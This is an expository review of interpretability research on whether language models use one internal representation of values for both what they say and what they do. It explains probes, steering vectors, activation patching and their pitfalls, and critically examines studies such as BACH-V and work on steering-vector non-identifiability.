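# What probes and steering can show about shared value representations in language models

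## The claim of a shared value representation and the tools used to test it

A large language model is a neural network that companies train first to predict text and then to act as an assistant. The assistant talks about values when asked, and it also makes decisions that involve values. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, have begun to ask whether the same internal mechanism underlies both.

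A model might answer "very much like me" when a questionnaire describes a person who thinks it important never to deceive anyone. Later, the same model handles email for a shop that has lost a customer's parcel, and it can either admit that the shop lost it or blame the courier. The questionnaire answer makes honesty a *stated value*, meaning something a model says it values in a questionnaire, a self-description or an explicit judgment. The email shows an *enacted value*, meaning the value that a model's choices or actions favour when it faces a task or dilemma.

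Suppose the model writes the honest email. One possible explanation is that the network holds a single quantity, roughly how much honesty counts, and uses it to produce both its stated and its enacted values. That quantity would be a *shared value representation*. A thermostat could work in a similar way, with the display and the boiler switch both reading one stored temperature, so that changing it would alter both the display and the room. In a second thermostat, the display and the boiler switch might each have their own stored temperature, both set to 20 degrees at the factory. The display matches the boiler's setting in both devices, so nobody can tell them apart by looking at the display and feeling the radiator.

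If a single internal representation of a value governed both what a language model says and what it does, a developer could use a questionnaire to predict the model's decisions, or correct both its statements and its actions by correcting that representation. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) come close to claiming that models have such a shared representation. They conclude from experiments on six open models and ten values that models maintain "structured value representations that bridge abstraction and action".

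### How far words and deeds agree

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agreement there is by measuring both sides in ten models from American and Chinese companies, all released in 2025 or earlier. Stated values were measured with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), in which respondents rate 40 short portraits of people from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". The answers give a score for each of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, security and power.

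VALACT-15K tests enacted values with 15,000 questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. For each request, two language models wrote one action per value, and the researchers sorted the resulting twenty actions into five four-option questions. In one scenario, a separated parent learns that the other parent will take their three-year-old son to a new partner's house for a bouncy-castle day, without the discussion they had agreed on. The options include insisting on being consulted about all such plans in future and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy himself.

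Each model thus had two profiles of ten numbers, one from the questionnaire and one from how often it picked each value's action. The two profiles correlated at only 0.32 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.41, for the 47 human participants who passed the attention checks. When the researchers named a value and asked four of the models for the action that best reflected it, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time, so ignorance of the values does not explain the mismatch between their profiles.

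The figure of 0.32 deserves some caution, though. The ten models' results on the scenarios correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00, so they are nearly one profile measured ten times. The figure is also imprecise because it is a correlation over only ten values, and the standard formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Finally, the scenario prompts asked for the "most appropriate" or "best" action in somebody else's predicament, which is closer to giving advice than to acting.

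The match between a model's stated and enacted values also depends on which answers researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in abstract questions with how they ranked them in dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could answer that way in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to zero or below. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found over 4,941 scenarios that asking a model to reason first does not close the gap between stated and enacted values either.

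*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on honesty. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way under various conditions, then measured how often they did. Predictions and behaviour correlated at 0.08 on a test of lying under pressure, and at 0.04 over all nine tests. Showing the models the exact test items raised the overall correlation to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. So even where a model's predictions correlate with its behaviour, general knowledge of how AI assistants behave may be enough to explain the correlation.

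A shared representation is still possible. A variable for honesty could affect both what the model says and what it does, but if the decision also depended on the employer's instructions, the cost of a refund and many other things, the two would often differ. Strong agreement wouldn't have proved that the representation is shared either, since the second thermostat's outputs agree without one. To settle the question, researchers have to look inside the network and change things there.

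### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activation at the last token of the customer's complaint is (2, 1).

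The *residual stream* is the running sum of layer outputs at each token. Each layer takes in the sum so far and adds its own output to it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (what layer ℓ adds).

If the sum is (1, 0) and the next layer adds (1, 1), the result is our (2, 1). Most probes read from the residual stream and most steering writes to it, because every later layer can use whatever is added to the sum.

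A *direction* is a vector in activation space along which some property is thought to vary. For example, a candidate direction for honesty might be (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one. We measure how far the activation (2, 1) lies along it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

One way to find such a direction is to take the *mean difference*, the average activation on text with a property minus the average on text without it. If activations average (4, 5) on honest emails and (1, 1) on dishonest ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing that by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

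Another way is to train a *probe*, a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. For example, a researcher labels a thousand emails as honest or dishonest, fits a weight for each number in the activation, and checks the predictions on emails not used in the fitting. The weights of a linear probe also form a direction, generally a different one from the mean difference. Because someone has to supply the labels, a probe can only find concepts that the researcher was already looking for, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out.

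*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

With α = 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.8, 3.4), and its reading on the honesty direction rises from 2 to 5. The remaining layers then use the altered activation, and the researcher checks whether the email is more honest. If it is also longer or grovelling, that is an *off-target effect*, a change that steering causes in something other than the intended behaviour. A researcher can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. Removing the honesty direction from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is zero.

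In *activation patching*, the researcher replaces an activation in one run with the one recorded in another run, then measures the output. This doesn't require a constructed direction. For example, the researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activation at "France". They then run it on "The capital of Italy is", replace the activation at "Italy" with the stored one, and see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. In *cross-context patching*, the two runs are different kinds of task, such as a questionnaire and a decision. For honesty, the researcher would copy an activation from the questionnaire run into the run where the model writes the shop's email.

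### Four claims that need different evidence

The sentence "the model represents honesty" can mean at least four things.

1. The value can be decoded: the activations contain enough information to predict it.
2. A push along the direction is sufficient to move behaviour.
3. The model ordinarily uses the direction, in runs where nobody interferes.
4. The model uses the same variable for its statements and for its decisions.

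Probes test whether information can be decoded from a model's activations, but not the claims further down the list. An activation may carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, so Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to suggest hypotheses, which other methods must then test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the difference between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. It examines a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped that output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Much of what made the probe accurate therefore had little effect on the model's output.

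Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to change behaviour. If pushing the model's activations along a direction makes the emails honest, that direction can affect behaviour, but the model may not use it when it isn't being steered. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may act on several features at once or exploit unintended pathways. The best direction for a probe may also not be the best one for steering, because a probe's weights and the mean difference are mathematically different, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains.

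Removal and patching within one kind of task can test whether a model ordinarily uses a direction. If the model's choices become less honest after the direction is removed, the model was probably using it, provided the removal did no wider damage. Patching is a useful addition because it inserts a state that the model itself produced, although it too can activate pathways that are inactive in a normal run. Finding no effect with either method is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because networks often carry the same information along more than one path.

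Establishing the other three claims separately for questionnaires and decisions doesn't establish the claim about sharing. A researcher might show that one direction is decodable, potent and in use during questionnaires, do the same for decisions, and still have found two variables. A test of sharing has to connect the two tasks, and of the tools above, only cross-context patching carries a state from a statement into a decision. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as establishing "existence", "causality" and "transfer". Their probing evidence for transfer is that probes trained on descriptions of a value also score higher on reasoning about decisions that involve it, which shows only decoding in two settings. They also steer, but along the probe's own direction, assuming that a direction used to read a concept can also be used to write it.

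### Rival explanations

Six other explanations could account for results that look like a shared value representation. Under some of them nothing is shared, while under others something is shared but it is not a value.

The simplest alternative explanation is topic recognition. A sentence about telling the truth and a sentence about lying are both about honesty, so a direction that detects the topic will respond to both. This could explain Zhang and colleagues' results, because their training labels scored each token from 0 to 6 for its relevance to a value, not its endorsement of that value. A probe can also respond to vocabulary alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) guards against this by testing a moral probe on pairs of sentences that contain the same morally loaded verb.

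Prompt format can also mislead a probe. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests. When she rewrote ordinary requests in the layout of a test, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. After she retrained it on data in which layout no longer correlated with the label, this error rate fell to 7.2%. Value research is open to the same mistake. The questionnaire and scenarios used by Huang and colleagues both require answers in JSON, a structured data format, so a signal common to the two could reflect little more than the required format.

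General approval, or assent, is harder to exclude. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, extracted the main axis along which Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations varied as it supported or opposed 175 value statements. They derived another axis from judgments of whether one letter precedes another in the alphabet, and the readings on the two axes correlated at 0.995. Steering the model along such an axis might make it both agree that honesty describes it and approve the honest email. The shared variable would then be something like "yes", with no special connection to honesty. Items on which the honest answer is "no" would help to separate assent from honesty.

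If researchers build a direction by comparing runs in which the prompt tells the model to be honest with runs in which it does not, the direction may also include a general tendency to follow instructions. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) found that the mechanisms behind prompted and unprompted values only partly overlap, and that the prompted one strengthens compliance even in distant tasks such as jailbreaking, where a user tries to get round a model's safeguards.

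A *persona* is the character a model plays, set by default training, a prompt or fine-tuning. Pushing a model towards the character of a scrupulous clerk may make it both profess and practise honesty, along with unrelated traits such as punctuality and good spelling. A large steering effect doesn't rule out this explanation. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), reversing the sign of a steering vector changed the probability that a Gemma model chose a given task from about 1% to about 99%, but the vector could still have worked by changing the model's persona.

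The last rival explanation is that two separate mechanisms receive correlated inputs. Developers train models to speak well of honesty and to behave honestly, and training could produce a different mechanism for each. The same cue, perhaps the word "deceive" or a customer's complaint, would then activate both. A probe could detect the cue in either task, and steering along it could change both outputs. The model would still have a shared value representation if the common input encoded how much weight to give honesty, though further upstream than anyone had looked, but not if the input encoded only that honesty had come up. To distinguish these cases, an experiment has to change the weight on honesty while keeping the subject, layout, instructions and persona the same.

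## Why readable, steerable and used directions can differ

A network with only two internal numbers is enough to show how probing, steering and removal can all suggest a shared mechanism where none exists. Write its activation as h = (s, d). The number s alone sets how strongly the model endorses honesty in a questionnaire, and d alone sets how strongly it favours the honest email to the customer. Neither number affects the other, but both depend on t, the topic of the prompt, which measures how much the text is about honesty:

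s = t + a

d = t + b

Here a stands for everything else that influences the statement, and b for everything else that influences the decision. All three variables are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network therefore has two separate mechanisms with correlated inputs.

### Two variables that look like one

A linear probe trained to predict the statement will get the weights (1, 0), since the first number is the answer. The same probe also predicts decisions better than chance, because s and d correlate at 0.5 and so have the same sign for two prompts out of three.

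Suppose the researcher instead subtracts the mean for prompts with low s from the mean for prompts with high s. The topic t and the other influences a contribute equally to s, so on average half of any unusually high s comes from t, which also raises d. If the high-s prompts average 2 for s and the low-s prompts average −2, their averages for d are 1 and −1. The difference is (4, 2), or (0.89, 0.45) once scaled to length one.

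The researcher made this direction from statements alone, but steering one unit along it moves the decision by 0.45 as well as the statement by 0.89. The effect on decisions reflects only a correlation in the prompts, not a discovery about the network. The average value of d differed between the two groups, so the direction has a d component, and steering along it changes d directly.

Removing the direction gives the same false impression. For a prompt with s = 2 and d = 2, removal leaves (−0.4, 0.8), so the model leans against honesty in the questionnaire and favours the honest email much less than before. Because the removal changed both variables, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ordinarily uses this direction for both tasks.

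Steering along the probe's weights would have given the right answer here, moving the statement by 1 and the decision by 0. But a probe's weights can also point in a misleading direction, so researchers should not always steer with them.

### What a probe's weights measure

People weigh a cat by standing on the scales with it and subtracting their own weight. The owner's weight has a coefficient of −1 in this calculation, but it does not fall when the cat gains weight.

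The same thing happens in a network whose activation is (s, t). Suppose a researcher wants to read a, the part of the statement that does not come from the topic. Since a = s − t, the perfect probe has weights (1, −1), where the −1 cancels out the topic. But prompts with high a and prompts with low a are equally about honesty on average, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would raise s and lower t, which no ordinary change in a does.

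Statisticians call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the activation changes with the signal a pattern. The *Fisher discriminant* is a standard formula for the filter:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two classes' mean activations. Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that measures how much each number in the activation varies, and how the numbers vary together, among examples with the same label. Multiplying Δμ by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, and uses correlations to cancel noise. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score, linear or nonlinear, separates them better than the projection onto Σ⁻¹Δμ.

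Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of all the activations recovers the pattern. In the first network, s and d each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so the probe weights (1, 0) become (2, 1), which is the mean difference. The filter and the pattern point in the same direction only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in every direction within each class.

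Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and researchers usually have fewer labelled examples than that, so Σ has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a constant λ to each entry on its diagonal:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects for covariance as far as the data allow, and when λ is very large, it returns the mean difference. If a in the second network takes only the values +1 and −1, the direction is near (1, −1) for tiny λ, is (2, −1) at λ = 1, and approaches (1, 0) as λ grows. Researchers can vary λ to get directions between a probe and a mean difference, and test which works best for each use.

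### Probing and steering at the same side effect

Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker did this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They studied truthfulness, with true and false answers to the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, with 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews. Neither concept is a value. A model can represent whether an answer is true without representing how much honesty should count in a decision. The experiment is therefore evidence about probing and steering as methods, but it doesn't show what models do with values.

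Steering in any direction has a larger effect when it is stronger, so to compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker allowed each one the same amount of side effects. They measured side effects by how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same. They set the limit at the divergence that the mean-difference direction caused at one modest strength. This limit was between 0.001 and 0.003 nats, depending on the model and concept.

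At that budget, they measured how much each direction changed the model's behaviour. For truthfulness, they used the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the log-odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

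Probing worked best near λ = τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. There, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with only 60–89% when the mean difference was the probe. Steering was strongest between λ = 10τ and λ = 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The contrast is clearest in Gemma. Its mean difference for truthfulness barely beat guessing as a probe (60% versus 50%), yet steering along it improved the true answer's margin by 0.56 nats, almost as much as in Qwen.

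Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering with the mean difference had no effect. In 55 of the 59 cases, the two sets of near-best directions did not overlap, although the criterion allowed them to. The order also held in the main layers when the probe and the steering used matching texts, and in the four cases where the researchers could repeat the comparison by rotating the activation instead of adding to it.

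The size of the gap varies much more than its sign. The table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect when both have the same side effect.

| Concept | Model | Different texts for probing and steering | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
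| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

For truthfulness in Gemma, dropping an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, which is why the direction at λ = τ now has a larger effect. A direction closer to the mean difference had a larger effect still. The sentiment rows changed because the probe and the steering prompt now use the same short text. Previously, the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt had only the first 24 and a closing phrase. The probe's direction appeared weak only after this change.

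For a third concept, a probe's direction was nearly as good for steering as the mean difference in two of the three models. The researchers asked the models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and steered towards "unknown". Abstaining is closer to a decision than a shift in word probabilities is. On questions where a model had been wrong and unsure, the mean difference raised the abstention rate by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18.

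These results make a failed steering experiment hard to interpret. Steering along a probe's weights may barely change a model's decisions even if the model uses the concept to make them, because the weights may point mostly along directions that help the probe cancel noise. Zhang and colleagues steered this way, so a weak effect in their study would be poor evidence that a value plays no part in the model's decisions.

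Better steering doesn't show that the mean difference is closer to the model's own variable either. Suppose that in the first network some behaviour depends on s + d. One unit along the probe's weights raises the sum by 1, while one unit along the mean difference raises it by 1.34. The mean difference has the larger effect because it changes two mechanisms at once, which a test of sharing needs to rule out. A budget measured on neutral sentences doesn't prevent this, since both mechanisms may be irrelevant to those sentences. Such a budget also leaves out side effects on other behaviours.

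The experiment also has limits. Most researchers train their probes by logistic regression, and with few examples the resulting weights can differ from the formula's. The experiment measured shifts in the margin between a true and a false answer, and such a shift need not change which answer the model gives.

### Moving directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also asked whether a direction found in one model works in another. They fitted linear maps between the two models' activations on 12,800 neutral texts, because the models store activations in different coordinates. They carried a steering vector, which is a displacement, through the map from the first model to the second. A probe reads activations, so for probes they used the reverse map, in effect translating the second model's activation into the first model's coordinates and reading it there.

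A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference, used for steering, had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. If this gap is real, directions for reading a concept transfer between models better than directions for changing it, and a probe that works in two settings is weak evidence that one steering direction will work in both.

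The evidence for it is rather thin. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds fixed in advance. Probe scores near the ceiling hide losses, and on a scale without that problem the probe kept 65–79% and came out ahead in nine cases rather than eleven. The maps also fitted text about the two concepts worse than neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. All twelve comparisons use the same three models, so a quirk in one model would affect most of them.

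### The argument that many vectors steer alike

In the cases so far, each direction had a definite effect, and the difficulty was choosing the right one. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that we cannot identify a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour. Their main argument has three steps.

First, for a small push the change in the model's output is roughly linear. If o is the vector of logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token, then adding αv to the activation gives

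o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where J, the *Jacobian*, is the matrix of how much each logit changes per unit of change in each number of the activation.

Second, suppose a direction n has no effect on the output, so Jn = 0. All such directions form the *null space* of J.

Third, we can then add any multiple of n to v without changing its effect on the output, because J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv. Since β can be any number, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions have the same effect.

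Suppose the toy network has a third number, n, that no later layer reads. Adding either (1, 0, 5) or (1, 0, −5) raises the statement by 1 and has no other effect on the output. Yet the two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.92, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The vectors (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, although the first affects only statements and the second only decisions. If null spaces are large, the angle between a "statement vector" and a "decision vector" is therefore a poor test of whether they act on the same mechanism.

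The algebra is correct, but it shows that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents only if J's null space contains more than the zero vector. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation, roughly 50,000 by 4,000 in Venkatesh and Kurapath's example. A matrix of that shape can have rank 4,000, and then its null space contains only the zero vector. Their assumptions require the rank to be at least 1, so that steering can have an effect, but set no upper limit on it. Their conclusion therefore requires the further assumption that J is rank-deficient.

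The research cited in support found that networks respond strongly in only a few directions. This makes it plausible that J has a low *effective* rank, with many directions having a small but nonzero effect. If the output responds to a direction at a hundredth of the usual rate, adding one unit along it barely changes the output, but adding a hundred units changes it as much as one unit along a typical direction. The vectors are therefore interchangeable only if they differ by a small amount along such directions. J also changes from prompt to prompt because the later layers are nonlinear, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The full result holds only for directions in the null space of J for every prompt.

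A second argument in the paper does not rely on null spaces. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A and undo this in the next layer's weights, the outputs stay the same, but the steering vector v becomes Av. This shows that a vector has meaning only relative to its network's coordinates. However, those coordinates are fixed for a researcher studying one finished model, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that nobody can exploit this symmetry without changing the weights.

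### Do the experiments find a null space?

A later version of the paper estimates the size of the null space from the wrong matrix, the covariance of the activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions with more than negligible variance. They found 57 to 63 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, and they treated the rest as having no effect on the output.

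Covariance describes the directions in which activations vary across prompts, whereas the Jacobian describes the directions to which the output responds. An activation that is zero on all 200 prompts has no variance, but the next layer may still respond strongly to a change in it. Also, 200 prompts can show variance in at most 199 directions, so the method would have classified at least 95% of Llama's dimensions and 90% of Qwen's as null regardless of how the network worked.

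For the behavioural experiments in the version that covers formality, politeness and humour, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a mean difference vector v for each trait from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added random vectors at right angles to v, then steered the same two models with the original and the altered vectors on 100 new prompts. They scored each output from 0 to 1 using word lists and stylistic features. With ten random vectors per trait, the average gap between the two sets of scores was 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, well below the 0.2 they had set as the limit for equivalence.

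This is a weak test, partly because the random addition may have been small. The recipe scales the addition so that the altered vector is about as long as v. A perpendicular addition must be short to leave the length nearly unchanged. For example, an addition a fifth as long as v lengthens the vector by 2% and turns it by 11 degrees. The test is also weak because the addition is random. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length one typically has a component of only about 0.016 along any particular direction. Even if the model had a single direction for formality, a random addition would almost always change the vector very little along that direction.

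To check the effect on the logits, Venkatesh and Kurapath added to v a random vector of the same length, and separately replaced v with a random vector. They divided the change in logits from the addition by the change from the replacement, got ratios between 0.49 and 0.90, and took values below 1 as support for their theory. But replacing v moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding to it does, because both v and its replacement count towards the distance. If the output responded equally to every direction and there were no null space, the expected ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71. Adding a vector that lay in the null space would give a ratio of 0. The six ratios in the paper average 0.70.

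The most puzzling result is that steering with the random vector alone achieved 95–100% of the efficacy of v. Under the null-space argument, the random vector has no effect on the output, so its efficacy should be zero. A random direction is also unlikely to make text as formal as a direction built for formality. A simpler explanation is that the ratio compares raw trait scores and neither vector changed them much, which would put the ratio near 100%.

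The experiment doesn't establish that the original vector v worked, which is necessary before asking whether another vector works equally well. Readers would need to know how far v moved the scores from those of the unsteered model, but the text and tables give no unsteered scores, and only a plot for formality includes a steering strength of zero.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the test with different kinds of prompts, such as medical questions, tweets and ethical dilemmas, the gaps between v and the altered vector grew to between 0.21 and 0.63 standard deviations. All 24 gaps, including those for the ordinary prompts, are above their own limit of 0.2, though they describe the gaps as mostly small.

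Sadeghi and Becker's transfer experiment is better evidence that dissimilar vectors can steer alike, because the steering demonstrably worked. They transferred the mean-difference vectors for sentiment from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. These vectors were nearly perpendicular to Gemma's own, with cosine similarities of −0.17 for Llama's and −0.02 for Qwen's, yet they had 72% and 70% of its effect. This is probably because most of the length of Gemma's own vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

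A mean difference vector contains everything that differed on average between two sets of prompts, including parts that don't affect the behaviour. All of these parts affect its cosine similarity to another vector. Preference vectors from different personas can therefore have low similarity even if they share a mechanism, and a vector from questionnaires can have high similarity to one from decisions even if the mechanisms differ. This matters even if nobody has proved that a null space exists.

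## Probing studies: from value descriptions to decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang and colleagues trained probes only on abstract descriptions of values, then applied them to stories and to reasoning about decisions. They argue that if a probe works on all three kinds of text, the model connects the abstract value to concrete action.

The ten values were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. The six open models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families.

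### Training on descriptions

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. One of the patriotism sentences is about its ability to unite diverse populations, while an unrelated one describes children playing by a pond at sunset. Each tested model then explained every sentence in up to 80 words, and these explanations became the training text. (The main text credits GPT-4o with the explanations, but the appendix gives one by Qwen3-8B.)

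GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. In Qwen3-8B's explanation of the patriotism sentence, "patriotism" scored 6, "nation" 4 and "loyalty" 3. The probe predicts this score from the activation x at each token:

score = max(0, w·x + b)

Zhang and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 90% of the texts. They kept the probe whose predictions correlated best with GPT-4o's scores on the other 10%, usually one from a middle layer. They also used that 10% to test the probe on abstract descriptions, so that test isn't fully independent. The tests on stories and decisions used new texts.

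GPT-4o wrote some of the stories, with instructions to make their relationship to the value ambiguous, and the others came from Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. In one story, a baker whose son is in the army adds an extra bun to soldiers' orders. For the decision test, the researchers applied the probes to text that the models themselves had written about such stories.

Each probe's scores were averaged over all the tokens in a text, and all ten probes were compared on all ten sets of texts. For example, the patriotism probe should score higher on texts about patriotism than the equality probe does. In all six models, the probes that matched the texts' value had the higher scores on descriptions, stories and decision reasoning. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated the stories for relevance to each value, and these ratings agreed well with the probes' scores.

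This is good evidence that the models' activations distinguish the ten subjects, and that the distinction carries over from definitions to stories. The value's name can't be the only cue, because some of the stories, including the baker's, never use it. A general signal for "this text is about values" can't explain the results either, since it would not separate patriotism from equality.

### Is the value held or only under discussion?

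The word scores measure relevance to a value rather than endorsement of it, and the training sentences were also chosen for relevance. The instructions required GPT-4o to use the value word in every relevant sentence, so a sentence calling patriotism an excuse for war would have counted as relevant, just like one praising it. A low probe score means that patriotism is absent rather than opposed.

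The researchers also instructed the three outside models to rate how much each text made them think of the value word. The models' ratings therefore confirm only that the probes detect relevance, as they were trained to do.

The test on decisions uses the model's commentary on values rather than its choices. The prompt for the "decision rationales", given in the appendix, is a story followed by an instruction to analyse it "only from the perspective of human-value". If a model writes about integrity because it was told to discuss values, an integrity probe should respond to that text whatever the model would do in the same situation.

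The study also doesn't measure stated values. The models judged whether texts were related to patriotism, but never reported whether they considered it important themselves. The probing results therefore connect recognising a value in a definition with recognising it in a story or commentary, but they don't connect a model's stated values with its behaviour.

Newer probes use labels that include opposition to a value but don't consistently separate it from irrelevance. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Schwartz's ten values on three combined datasets. In the first, 0 marks a negative example of the value, while in the second it marks an argument that doesn't draw on the value. The third has scores from −1 to 1, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so its midpoint became 0.5. A text with no bearing on security could thus get 0 or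 0.5, depending on the dataset.

These probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Liscio and colleagues used the probes to track values in ten-turn conversations while steering the assistant. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards security often made the assistant repeat itself in loops. A language model judge rated its coherence at 28.5 out of 100, down from about 93 without steering. Yet the probes' readings moved further towards security between the first turn and the last. Repeated talk of security may be enough to produce this shift, even when the text expresses no coherent position. The researchers acknowledge that they trained the probes on standalone texts and did not validate them against human judgments.

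### What steering changed in BACH-V

Steering could give better evidence than probing because it can change a model's choice. Zhang and colleagues steered each model along the probes' weights as it processed a text, then recorded the probability of each possible answer. The table lists their questions.

| Test | Question to the model | Answer that counts towards the value |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract description | Is the text related to the value? | Yes |
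| Story | Is the text related to the value? | Yes |
| Scenario with two options | What would you do? | The option that reflects the value |
| Conversation from a public dataset | Is B's behaviour reasonable? | Yes |

Positive steering made the models more likely to judge stories relevant and to choose the option that reflected the value, and negative steering made both less likely. In one scenario, Llama-3-8B had to choose between a long-planned hike with a friend and a rare concert. Without steering, it chose the hike, but when steered strongly towards individualism, it chose the concert. For abstract descriptions, the average probability of "yes" stayed near 50% at every steering strength.

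With stories too, steering changes whether the model judges a value to be relevant. In one story, a book reviewer praises a mediocre novel to get early copies of other books. Before steering, Qwen3-8B answered that the story was unrelated to integrity. Steered towards integrity, it answered that the story was related because the review could compromise integrity. In another story, a scientist's work is "sustained not by courage" but by ego, and steering towards courage made the model call the story related to courage. The model doesn't express approval of the reviewer or admiration for the scientist in either answer.

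Choices between two actions are closer to enacted values, but the scenario template makes option A the one that reflects the value. A direction that merely makes the answer "A" more likely would therefore appear to promote all ten values. The researchers do not describe a version of the test with the options reversed.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the answer letter can misrepresent the model's choice. A waiter offers a free dessert to two friends who have just eaten, and the options are to accept (A) or decline politely (B). Without steering, Llama-3-8B answered "A" but followed it with the text of option B. With strong negative steering, it answered "B" but then argued for accepting the dessert.

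The public conversations have a similar weakness, since "yes" always counts towards the value. In one, a user asks for technical details about how drugs affect dopamine, and the assistant refuses. Steering Mistral-7B strongly towards curiosity changed its judgement of whether the refusal was reasonable from "unknown" to "yes". Greater curiosity probably wouldn't make a model approve of withholding information, so a general push towards approval explains the change better. However, a few printed examples can't show how often this happened.

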